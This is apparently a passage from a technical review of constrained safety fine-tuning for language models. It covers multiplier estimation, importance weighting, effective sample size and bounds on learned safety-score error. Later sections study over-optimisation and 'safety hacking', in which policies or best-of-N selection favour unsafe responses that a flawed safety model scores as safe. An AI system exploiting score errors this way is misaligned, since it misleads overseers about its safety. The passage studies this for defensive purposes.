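Regularisation also helps methods that update λ during training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares training with and without it on a small simulated problem, over 15,000 policy updates. Regularisation substantially reduced the swings in reward and safety from one policy to the next. The published plot shows only one random seed for each sampling method, so it doesn't show how consistent the effect is.

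With several safety limits, more than one set of multipliers can be right. Huang and colleagues prove that only one set is right when no weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. If a developer included the same safety score twice, for example, only the sum of its two multipliers would matter. Having several right sets is harmless because they all lead to the same policy.

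### A network that cannot represent every policy

Even with the KL penalty, training can reach only the policies that the network's parameters can produce. Suppose a crude network can choose any probability of refusal in the three-response example but must divide the rest equally between full and partial answers. With β = 1 and a limit of 0.5, the right multiplier is 1.834 if the policy can be any distribution. At that multiplier, the best policy this network can represent refuses 63.6% of the time and has an average safety of 0.454, so even perfect training leaves it about 0.05 below the limit. The network needs a multiplier of about 1.924 to meet the limit.

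Zhang and colleagues analyse this gap in general. They assume that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters gives a policy that is close to it in two ways on every prompt. The absolute differences between the two policies' response probabilities sum to at most ν, and their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most ν. They call ν the parametrisation gap, which would be zero for a network that could represent every policy exactly.

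Let λ* be the right multiplier over all distributions and λ_p the right one for the network. With one safety limit, they prove that

|λ_p − λ*| ≤ √(2(M + β + Mλ_p)ν / μ)

Here M is the largest absolute value of the reward or of the safety score minus the limit, and μ is the curvature of the dual function at λ*. The distance between the multipliers is at most of order √ν, so ν has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. The bound is looser when μ is small, which happens when the responses to each prompt are about equally safe.

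They then bound the constraint error, the difference in average safety between the network's best policy and the ideal one. Let L be the largest curvature of the dual function.

| Multiplier used in training | Bound on the constraint error |
|---|---|
| λ*, from the offline calculation | √(2L(M + β + Mλ*)ν) |
| λ_p, the network's own | 2√((L + L²/μ)(M + β + Mλ_p)ν) |

The square root comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum. The network's best weighted objective at λ* is at most (M + β + Mλ*)ν below the best over all distributions. A policy whose average safety differs from the ideal by e has a weighted objective at least e²/(2L) below that best value. Because this minimum loss grows with the square of e, a small loss can accompany a much larger change in safety.

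When the multipliers are close, λ* has the smaller error bound, but that doesn't make it the better choice, because the actual errors can be far below both bounds. The crude network meets the safety limit exactly at λ_p and violates it at λ*.

The bounds also guarantee a small constraint error only when ν is very small. In the three-response example, the bound for λ* is about 3√ν, so a network with ν = 0.01 could have an error of up to 0.3. To guarantee an error below 0.05, ν would have to be under 0.0003. The theorems don't apply to the crude network because they require some network policy to exceed the limit by more than Mν. For this network Mν is 2, and even constant refusal exceeds the limit by only 0.5.

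Zhang and colleagues expect ν to be small for large models, but they don't estimate it for an actual one. Their experiments also use LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters, so the model can reach fewer policies than its full size suggests. But the proof of the bound for λ* only requires the network to approximate the ideal policy, not every possible one, so a network could do much better than its worst-case ν implies.

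Limited networks can also bring back ties. With the KL penalty, a mixture of two policies always has a higher weighted objective than the average of their two objectives, but a network may be unable to represent the mixture. Suppose, as an extreme case of the same example, that a network can produce only the reference policy or constant refusal. The two tie at λ = 2.10, which is the right multiplier for this network, even though constant refusal meets the limit and the reference policy violates it by 0.5. At λ* = 1.834, the reference policy has the higher weighted objective.

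### Training that stops short of the best policy

Training may not reach the right policy even when the network can represent it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each round of training ends with a weighted objective within ε of the best the network can achieve. Their theorem accounts for the effect of ε on the multiplier, but it describes the exact best policy at that multiplier, not the partly trained policy a developer would have.

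By the formula for the Lagrangian, a policy whose weighted objective is ε below the maximum over all distributions has a KL divergence of ε/β from the best policy π_λ. Such a policy can violate the limit by more than ε. In the three-response example with a limit of 0.5 and the right λ, a policy whose objective is only 0.01 below the maximum can violate the limit by 0.10 when β = 1, and by 0.33 when β = 0.1. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for control tasks, where the constraint error is at most proportional to √(ε/τ). A training curve that has almost levelled off is therefore weak evidence that the policy is as safe as the calculation predicted.

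Whether stopping training early leaves the policy unsafe or too cautious depends on where training starts. Lu and colleagues analyse natural policy gradient, a training method that, in a problem with a single step, closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in log-probabilities at each update. Suppose each update closes half the gap, starting from the reference policy in the three-response example with β = 1. Average safety is 0 at the start, then 0.27, 0.39 and 0.45 after one, two and three updates. Stopping at any of these points would leave a policy that violates the limit of 0.5, even though λ is exactly right. If the reference policy were safer than the limit requires, stopping early would more often leave the policy too cautious.

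The choice of training loss can also matter. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the weighted objective, whereas DPO trains it to minimise a surrogate loss on pairs of responses. If the network can't represent π_λ, the two may produce different policies. For the crude network at λ = 1.834, the policy that maximises the weighted objective has an average safety of 0.454, and the policy that minimises the DPO loss has 0.438. This increases the violation from about 0.05 to 0.06.

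The difference is small here, but more data or longer training would not remove it. When the pairs come from the reference policy, DPO gives most weight to responses that the reference policy often produces, while the weighted objective depends on the trained policy's responses. The difference can grow when training makes rare responses common.

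## Predicting a changed policy's safety from old samples

Failures can occur even when the multiplier λ is correct, but λ is also only an estimate from a limited number of the reference policy's responses. Sampling causes errors even if every score is exactly right, and these errors grow quickly as the new policy moves away from the old one.

### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which gives each stored response y the weight

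w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Each response sampled from the reference policy π_ref is weighted by w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so a response that the new policy π would give twice as often counts twice. The average of w(y) · g(x, y) over π_ref's responses, where g(x, y) is the safety score, equals π's average safety score. This holds only if π_ref can give every response that π can give, because reweighting can't account for responses that π_ref never gives.

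MoCAN uses a self-normalised version of these weights. Dividing each weight by their sum removes the normaliser Z_λ, which is unknown but the same for every response to a prompt. With N responses, the weight of response i becomes

w̃_i = exp((r_i + λg_i)/β) / Σ_j exp((r_j + λg_j)/β)

and Σ w̃_i g_i estimates the average safety of π_λ. This calculation, known as a softmax, needs only the scores, not the probability of the text.

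### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. If one of 128 responses has half the total weight, the estimate depends heavily on that single response. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ w̃_i²

The effective sample size (ESS) ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. In the case just described, it is about 4. If the weights were fixed numbers, the variance of the estimate would be Var(g)/ESS, the same as for ESS equally weighted responses.

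*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives an effective sample size of about N/(1 + χ²) for large N. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and because it squares the weights, it grows quickly when a few responses become much more likely. If no score exceeds G in absolute value, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4G²(1 + χ²)/N. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) notes that this bound is useful only when N is at least 1 + χ², because the squared error can never exceed 4G².

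Suppose the safety scores for a prompt follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and every response has the same reward. The scores under π_λ are then also normal with the same spread, but their mean is m = λ/β. A response with score g has weight exp(mg − m²/2), and 1 + χ² equals exp(m²). N responses therefore give about N · exp(−m²) effective samples, so 128 responses give about 47 at m = 1 and only 2.3 at m = 2. At m = 3 the formula gives 0.016, but an effective sample size can't be below 1, so the approximation has broken down.

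*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a less pessimistic rule. It proves that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate in a fairly general setting, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. In the normal example the KL divergence is m²/2, so the threshold is about 7 samples at m = 2 and 90 at m = 3, whereas 1 + χ² is about 55 and 8,100. The rules differ partly because rare sets of samples, in which one enormous weight throws the estimate far off, dominate mean squared error. Both thresholds grow very fast, and at a KL divergence of 10 even the milder rule requires about 22,000 responses per prompt.

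### Why small samples can make λ too large

A self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the sampled scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The highest of 128 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.6, and the highest of 16 about 1.8. If the safety limit is above the average highest score, no value of λ makes the estimate reach it, even though a policy that meets the limit exists.

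*Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2014) describes the same effect in statistical physics. As the exponent grows, the largest sampled value dominates a sum of exponentials, and the logarithm of the sum becomes a straight line. For the estimated dual function, the slope of that line is the average best sampled score minus the limit. If the slope is negative, the estimated function keeps falling and has no minimum.

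The estimate is also too low, on average, for limits below this ceiling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax estimate of the slope is biased because it is a nonlinear function of the sample. The dual function contains the logarithm of Z_λ, and the developer has to replace Z_λ with a sample average. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimated logarithm is too low on average. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this bias for a log-normaliser estimated from reference samples and shows that it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the normal example with β = 1, the gap is about (exp(λ²) − 1)/2N when N is large. It is zero at λ = 0 and widens as λ grows, so the estimated slope is too low and the minimum of the estimated function lies too far to the right.

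For normal scores there is an exact formula for the bias in the slope. Raising one response's score slightly raises its own weight at the rate (λ/β) · w̃(1 − w̃), and integration by parts then gives

average estimate = m · (1 − E[1/ESS])

where m is the true mean and ESS is the effective sample size computed from the sample. With 128 responses, the average estimate is about 0.98 when the true mean is 1, but only about 1.78 when the true mean is 2. The policy looks less safe than it is, so the search settles on too high a multiplier. The table gives the λ that the search would find with β = 1 and a very large number of prompts.

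| Responses per prompt | λ for a limit of 1 | λ for a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.20 | no solution |
| 128 | 1.02 | 2.43 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

In experiments with real scores and 1,000 prompts, Huang and colleagues also found that λ was too large when they used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly for strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less. With 128 responses per prompt, λ settled by about 600 prompts, at least for reasonably large margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses than the number of prompts.

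The normal example suggests why. Adding prompts averages out errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt. If the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error with 600 prompts is about 0.04. But the bias has the same sign on every prompt, so averaging doesn't remove it, and only more responses per prompt reduce it. With a true mean of 2 and 128 responses per prompt, the bias is about 0.22.

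Real safety scores are bounded and rewards vary, so the exact figures don't carry over to a language model. The bias may not matter much in one easier case. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same kind of log-average and argues that its bias and variance are well controlled under realistic conditions. Its rewards are mostly 0 or 1, so no response can have more than exp(1/β) times the weight of another. Reward and safety scores that span many points allow much larger ratios.

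A multiplier that is too large at least makes the policy safer than required. In the example with a limit of 2, the trained policy's average safety would be 2.43, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 3 instead of 2.

### When the error makes λ too small

In the normal example, a small sample pulls the estimate towards the reference policy's average. This makes λ too large only if the new policy has to be safer than the reference policy. Suppose instead that each extra point of safety lowers the reward by 3 points, and that the safety limit is −2, well below the reference average of 0. With β = 1, the right λ is 1. The combined score then falls by 2 for each extra point of safety, and the new policy's average safety is −2.

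A sample of 128 responses contains too few very unsafe ones, so the estimated average safety is now too high. The search returns a λ of about 0.57, and the trained policy's average safety is −2.43, which violates the limit by 0.43. The bias is the same size as before, but now it makes the policy less safe than required.

A limit above the reference average does not rule out this error either. The sample may be missing a rare response that is unsafe but has a high reward, as in this example with β = 1 and a limit of 0.5:

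| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4995 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.4995 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 8 | −2 |

A sample of 128 responses has an 88% chance of containing no harmful ones. If such a sample is split evenly between cautious and ordinary responses, the estimated multiplier λ is exactly 1, because at that value the two kinds of response have equal combined scores and the estimated average safety is 0.5, which just meets the limit. But the best policy at λ = 1 gives the harmful response 13% of the time, so its true average safety is 0.18, which is 0.32 below the limit. The correct multiplier is about 1.46.

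More prompts help in this case, because if every prompt had these three possible responses, some of the samples would include the harmful one. With 128 responses to each of a very large number of prompts, λ would be about 1.39 and the violation about 0.04. If the harmful response were instead 100 times rarer and had a reward of 12.6, the best policy at each λ would be almost unchanged. But 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each would then yield only 1.3 harmful responses on average, with a 28% chance of none. One or two would barely affect an average over 1,000 prompts, so λ would stay close to 1.

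The reward does not have to be as large as 12.6. At β = 0.1, rewards of 1.26 for the harmful response and 0.1 for the ordinary one would have the same effect.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis for cases like this. To estimate how often the new policy produces a rare event, a developer needs about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new policy, conditioned on that event, from the reference policy. For a single harmful response, exp(D) is one divided by the response's probability under the reference policy, which is 1,000 in the first version of the example and 100,000 in the second. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very probably too low.

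The effective sample size computed from the samples does not reveal this problem. When the harmful response is missing and λ = 1, all the weights are equal and the computed value is 128, the maximum. The formula N/(1 + χ²), which takes the harmful response into account, gives about 7. The problem is milder in the normal example at m = 2, where the formula gives 2.3 but the value computed from a sample is typically 9 or more, because most samples lack the extreme scores that would have the largest weights.

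Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the usual formula for effective sample size relies on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a rough estimate. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) adds that the measure can't fully describe how well the weighting works for any particular quantity, such as one safety score. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, though a low one is good evidence that it is unreliable.

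### Weighting, prediction and doubly robust estimates

A developer can also estimate a new policy's safety without importance weighting. If the new policy can be sampled but people have labelled only the old policy's responses, the developer can train a model ĝ to predict the labels, draw responses from the new policy, and average ĝ's predictions for them. This model-based estimate, also called the direct method, doesn't require the two policies to overlap, but ĝ must be accurate, on average, on the new policy's responses.

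A doubly robust estimate starts with the model-based one and corrects it with the weighted errors of ĝ on the labelled responses:

average of ĝ over new responses + average of w · (g − ĝ) over old responses

Suppose the old policy refuses 80% of the time and answers fully 20% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Refusals have a safety score of 1 and full answers have a score of 0, so the new policy's true average score is 0.2. The model ĝ predicts the correct score for refusals but predicts 0.5 for full answers.

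- The model-based estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
- An unweighted correction subtracts the model's average error on the old responses, which is 0.1, and gives 0.5.
- The doubly robust correction gives full answers a weight of 4, because the new policy produces them four times as often. It subtracts 0.4 and gives 0.2, the true value.

The estimate is right on average if either ĝ or the weights are right, a property statisticians call double robustness. If ĝ is perfect, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are right, the correction removes ĝ's errors on average. The estimate can still fail when both are wrong or the sample is poor. For example, if the labelled sample happened to contain no full answers, the correction would be zero and the estimate would go back to 0.6.

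*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this failure. When two policies barely overlap, nearly all the weights in a typical sample are close to zero. The correction then almost vanishes, and the doubly robust estimate keeps most of the model-based estimate's error. Occasionally a sample includes a response with a huge weight, which makes the variance large.

These alternatives are of limited use for choosing λ in advance, because developers can't sample responses from a policy that doesn't exist yet. After training, a developer with perfect scores wouldn't need weights, because they could score fresh responses directly.

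### Results for language models

Recent experiments suggest that weighting one language model's responses to evaluate another works poorly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 user prompts to estimate the quality of other policies, treating GPT-5's scores as the truth. The effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the total, or about 20 to 35 responses, for a larger model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for a deliberately unhelpful policy. Even for a copy of the original model with a different random seed, it was only 26%, although it should have been close to 100%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to unreliable token probabilities, which they had to recompute after the responses were written.

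They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% for the three changed policies. Rankings based on these weights still put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, while guessing would get 50%. One likely reason is that nearly equal weights give roughly the old policy's average, whichever policy the developer wants to evaluate. With fresh responses, the best model-based estimate ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly and the best doubly robust one 94.1%, so the weighted correction did not improve the ordering.

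Landesberg and Narayan mainly blame coverage. They define a region that contains 90% of each new policy's responses, and only 19% to 49% of the old responses fall within it for the changed policies. They also prove that the standard error is at least proportional to

(a / √c) · √(1 + χ²)

where a and c are the shares of the new and old responses in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within it. They calculate that standard errors are 24 to 61 times higher as a result. Coverage of 19% to 49% makes the first factor only 1.3 to 2.1, however, so most of the increase must come from the mismatch within the region. The changed policy with the best coverage also has the largest increase.

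These figures probably overstate the difficulty of estimating λ. The weight of a long response under another model is a product of many token ratios, so small differences at each token multiply into extreme weights. MoCAN's weights depend only on the combined scores, so two different texts with the same scores get the same weight. PECAN is more prone to extreme weights because it computes its scores from the log-probabilities of whole responses under trained models.

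Xiang and colleagues' method gives more weight to labelled responses that are close in meaning to the new model's responses, as measured by a text-embedding model. It does not use token probabilities. In one test, they used labels collected for other models to estimate how often people preferred each of two models' responses to those of rival models. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

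| Estimate | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Weighting by meaning | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The improvement is large, but the method assumes that the prediction model makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. That assumption may be reasonable for general quality, but it is riskier for safety, where changing one number in a set of medical instructions can make a harmless response dangerous.

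Reinforcement learning provides evidence about how soon samples go out of date. To save time, some training systems learn from responses that an earlier version of the model wrote, and use importance weights to correct for the difference. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that developed MoCAN, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with responses up to 10 updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, then KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. They kept training stable, even with responses 128 updates old, by lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size fell and subtracting a baseline that reduces the variance of each update. On a tool-use task, this method reached 27.8% accuracy in 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% in 420 GPU-hours for training on fresh responses.

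Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, kept drawing samples from the initial version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model while they trained it. Importance weighting stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. A formula that assumes normally distributed log-weights, as in the normal example, predicted step 14. The actual weights had a heavier tail, so such calculations may be too optimistic for real text. The number of steps depends on the learning rate and is a poor guide to how far a complete safety-training run would move a policy.

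Many of these systems also cap the largest weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a cap limits the average squared weight, which makes training more stable, but introduces a bias that depends on how much weight the cap removes. In an offline search for λ, a cap would reduce the influence of the responses that the new policy favours most. In the normal example, this would pull the estimate further towards the reference policy's average and add to the bias that a small sample already causes.

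## When the learned safety score is wrong on new outputs

Even with unlimited samples, an offline calculation can only estimate the new policy's average learned safety score, while the developer cares about true safety. The score model is usually trained on responses from the reference policy. Training the new policy then makes some responses much more common, so the score model's errors on those responses matter more.

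### An error that training magnifies

In the three-response example, suppose the safety model gives the refusal a score of 1 but its true score is 0.4, perhaps because it opens with a polite refusal and then reveals part of the dangerous information. With β = 1 and a limit of 0.5, the offline search still returns λ = 1.834, because it uses only the learned scores. The trained policy gives this response 62% of the time. The policy's average learned score is 0.5, exactly at the limit, but its true average is about 0.13, which is 0.37 below the limit.

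The reference policy gives the same response only a third of the time, so the error lowers its true average by just 0.2. A developer who checked the safety model on the reference policy's outputs would see little more than half of the error that appears after training. The gap widens as λ rises:

| λ | Share of refusals | Learned average | True average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.58 | −0.63 | 0.05 |
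| 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.834 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

No choice of λ would fix this, because the safest response has a true score of 0.4 and so no policy can reach an average of 0.5. The learned scores make the limit look achievable, so the search for λ ends normally.

### Why the errors are mostly overestimates

Safety training favours responses with high learned scores. Some of these responses are safe, and others score high only because the safety model overestimates their safety. The formula for the reweighted policy treats both kinds alike, so errors that average zero over the reference policy's responses usually don't average zero over the trained policy's.

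Suppose that under the reference policy the true safety scores for a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, and that the safety model adds an independent normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a fairly good model, since its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. If every response has the same reward, reweighting raises the average true score by λ/β and the average error by 0.25λ/β. A fifth of any apparent improvement is therefore error, so a policy with an average learned score of 2 has an average true score of 1.6.

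*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem for reward models. The optimised policy may often produce outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, so the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour. According to the review, typical results for language models include repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

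A larger error can make extra weight on safety counterproductive. If g is the true score and ĝ the learned one, true average safety changes with λ by the same within-prompt covariance rule that links two safety limits:

E_x[Cov(g, ĝ)] / β

Raising λ improves true safety only while this average covariance is positive. Suppose the refusal's true score were −0.5, which is worse than the partial answer's. True average safety would rise from −0.71 at λ = 0 to about −0.42 at λ = 2, then fall towards −0.5 as λ grew further. The learned average would keep rising towards 1. Past some point, a higher learned score comes with a lower true one, which researchers call over-optimisation.

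### Errors that come from comparison data

Some errors in the learned safety score exist before the policy shifts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models underestimate costs when a few outcomes are extremely bad. In its example, a robot that hits an obstacle becomes more likely to have further accidents, so a few runs have very large total costs.

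Comparisons contain little information about how large such costs are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer the lower-cost of two runs more than 99.99% of the time whether the costs differ by 10 or by 100. Suppose 5% of runs have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the average is 5. A model that assigns the bad runs a cost of 10 ranks every pair correctly, but it puts the average at 0.5. A policy with these costs would appear to satisfy a limit of 1, even though its true average is five times that limit.

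Li and colleagues change the training loss to push the learned cost of an unsafe run above a positive threshold δ, instead of just above zero as the usual loss does. They prove that, from the same starting point, this gives unsafe runs higher learned costs than the usual loss would. That should reduce the underestimate, but the proof doesn't show that the learned costs match the true ones. If δ is too small, the model still underestimates rare disasters, and if it is too large, the policy becomes overcautious.

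*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost model from Safe RLHF, which MoCAN also uses, and finds that it reacts to keywords more than to meaning. In one case, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. The cost model rates this response as unsafe. It also rates a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal calls the method dangerous and unethical.

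Mistakes of this kind make a policy overcautious. Pandit and colleagues warn that harmful responses can also pass if they avoid the flagged words. This second kind of error is more worrying here, because training for a low learned cost would make such responses more common.

They blame part of the problem on the number of comparisons. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairs to rank but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the ranking loss can outweigh the label loss and move a safe but slightly worse response to the unsafe side of the boundary. They call this a structural flaw, which seems too strong. Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores for the same prompt, not where zero falls, so if the labels and rankings agree, some set of scores satisfies both. Whether training finds one depends on how it balances the two losses.

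Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels. It agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time on prompts and responses they collected. That is a good score, but the remaining 8% could matter much more after training if the new policy often produces the kinds of responses the classifier gets wrong.

### A bound that uses the error on reference responses

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm these errors can do. They measure the score error on pairs of independent responses from the reference policy to the same prompt. The root-mean-square gap between the true and learned differences in safety within a pair is at most ε. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels, so it doesn't count as an error.

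Their theorem applies to a required margin over the reference policy. The true improvement falls short of this margin by at most

(1 + √(1 + χ²)) · ε / √2

Here χ² is the trained policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy, so the squared importance weight w² averages 1 + χ² over the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues write the bound as (√(1/2) + √(1/2 + D₂)) · ε and call D₂ the χ² divergence, but in their proof the average of w² is 1 + 2D₂, so their D₂ is half of χ².

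The proof has four steps:

1. For each response, let e be the true score minus the learned score, minus the average of that difference over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The difference between two independent values of e has twice the variance of one value. The root mean square of e under the reference policy is therefore at most ε/√2.
2. According to the learned scores, the trained policy achieves the full margin. Its true improvement can fall short by at most the average of |e| under the trained policy plus the average of |e| under the reference policy.
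3. An average absolute value never exceeds the root mean square, so the reference policy's part is at most ε/√2.
4. Importance weighting turns the trained policy's part into the average of w|e| over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w, which is √(1 + χ²), times that of e. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

A small change to the proof gives a tighter bound. Because e averages zero on every prompt under the reference policy, the third step is unnecessary, and the trained policy's average of e equals the reference policy's average of (w − 1)e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the shortfall to √χ² · ε/√2. This bound goes to zero as the trained policy approaches the reference policy, while the published bound never falls below √2 · ε.

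In the three-response example, ε is 0.4 and χ² is about 0.39. The true average is −0.2 for the reference policy and 0.13 for the trained policy, so the true improvement of 0.33 is 0.17 short of the required 0.5. The published bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.62, and the tighter one allows up to 0.18. The violation of the absolute limit was larger, at 0.37, because the safety model also overestimates the reference policy's average by 0.2, an error that cancels when the constraint is a margin over the reference policy.

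Both bounds grow quickly as the policy shifts. If the learned scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, as in the importance-weighting example, √(1 + χ²) equals exp(m²/2) for a policy that raises the average learned score by m. With ε = 0.1, the published bound is about 0.19 at m = 1, 0.59 at m = 2 and 6.4 at m = 3. That last bound guarantees nothing useful, because the possible shortfall is more than twice the required improvement.

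The real shortfall may be much smaller, because Cauchy–Schwarz allows for the worst case, in which the errors are largest on the responses that training favours most. In the earlier example with an independent error, the shortfall was always a fifth of the learned improvement and never grew exponentially. A developer can't tell from ε alone which case applies, because ε measures how large the errors are, not which responses they affect.

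### A bound for every response

Latham and Moharrami give a bound with no χ² term. They start with a fixed set of N comparisons and fit the reward and safety scores to it. They then find λ by gradient steps, starting from zero and raising λ by an amount proportional to the remaining shortfall in the learned average. After T steps, with high probability, the true violation is at most

ε₂ + L̂R / (T + 1)

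The first term, ε₂, is the largest error that the safety score can have on any response to any prompt. In the second term, L̂ is an upper limit on how fast the learned average safety can change with λ, and R is an upper limit on the multiplier.

The second term comes from how λ approaches its final value. The steps are short enough that λ never overshoots, so the shortfall can only shrink. Let the shortfall after T steps be s. Each earlier step moved λ by at least s/L̂, and the remaining distance is at least s/L̂ because safety can't rise faster than L̂ per unit of λ. The whole distance is therefore at least (T + 1)s/L̂. It is also at most R, so s is at most RL̂/(T + 1). In the three-response example, L̂ is 1 and R is about 4.8, so 100 steps bring this term below 0.05. More steps can make it arbitrarily small but have no effect on ε₂.

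Neither this bound nor Huang and colleagues' bound includes a term for reward-model errors. Such errors can change λ, but the search still selects a policy whose average learned safety score meets the limit, and that average differs from the true one only because of the safety model's errors. The reward model can still affect safety indirectly, because it influences which responses the policy produces more often and therefore which of the safety model's errors matter.

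The bound of Latham and Moharrami avoids χ² by making strong assumptions about the scores:

- **Linear scores.** Each true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Once the weights are accurate, the scores are accurate everywhere, including on responses that nobody has compared. If the true scores are not linear in these features, an error remains however many comparisons there are. The theorem's estimate of ε₂ also doesn't automatically apply to a neural network that learns its own features.
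- **Full coverage.** The set of possible responses is finite, and the reference policy gives every one of them some probability. The comparisons must also reveal every weight. If a feature hardly varies among the compared responses, the data say little about its weight and the guarantee becomes weak.
- **Exact expectations.** The search computes average safety exactly, by summing over all responses. That is practical for a short list of candidates but unrealistic for free text. With sampled responses, the errors in λ described in the previous section come on top of the bound.
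- **Fixed prompts.** The guarantee covers only one known set of prompts.

The theorem also applies to the exact reweighted policy, so it leaves out the errors of a network that can only approximate it.

When the assumptions hold, ε₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The number needed can still be very large if scores cover a wide range. The estimate of ε₂ includes the factor 2 + exp(2B) + exp(−2B), where B is the largest possible size of a score. This factor is about 9.5 when B is 1 and about 22,000 when B is 5. It reflects a difficulty that Li and colleagues also describe. Annotators almost always agree when scores are far apart, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference. Latham and Moharrami derive a second estimate that depends less on this factor when N is large, and a more conservative algorithm that tightens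 the limit by ε₂.

The two theorems account for policy shift differently. Huang and colleagues need only an average error on reference responses, but they multiply it by a factor that grows with the shift. Latham and Moharrami need no such factor because they assume a model that extends correctly from the compared responses to all others. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural safety model, whose scores may be wrong when training produces unfamiliar outputs.

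### Over-optimisation in experiments

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation concern rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the policy's score under a better, "gold" reward model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also found that larger reward models and more training data reduce the effect, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) notes.

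*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies best-of-N selection when both the reward model and the safety model are imperfect. The system generates N responses, discards those the safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. The paper calls it "safety hacking" when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe.

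A system with a very accurate safety model can still be likely to return an unsafe response. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model ranks all of them above every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response whenever it draws at least one, which happens 63% of the time when it samples N = 100 responses and 99% of the time when N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that a large enough N can make an unsafe result almost certain even when the share of unsafe responses and the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small.

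They also tested the effect on a language model. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 893 harmful or adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked them with the reward model from Safe RLHF. A separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark stood in for true safety. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. A language model grading the responses for both safety and usefulness also gave lower scores as N grew, even though the learned reward rose.

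The result depended heavily on the reward model. With Skywork, a newer reward model, and the same responses, filter and safety labels, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. With either model, 1.6% of results at N = 256 were unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. Nearly all of the difference between the two models came from cases where both safe and unsafe responses passed. The Safe RLHF reward model picked an unsafe response over a safe one in 11.7% of results, compared with 5.3% for Skywork.

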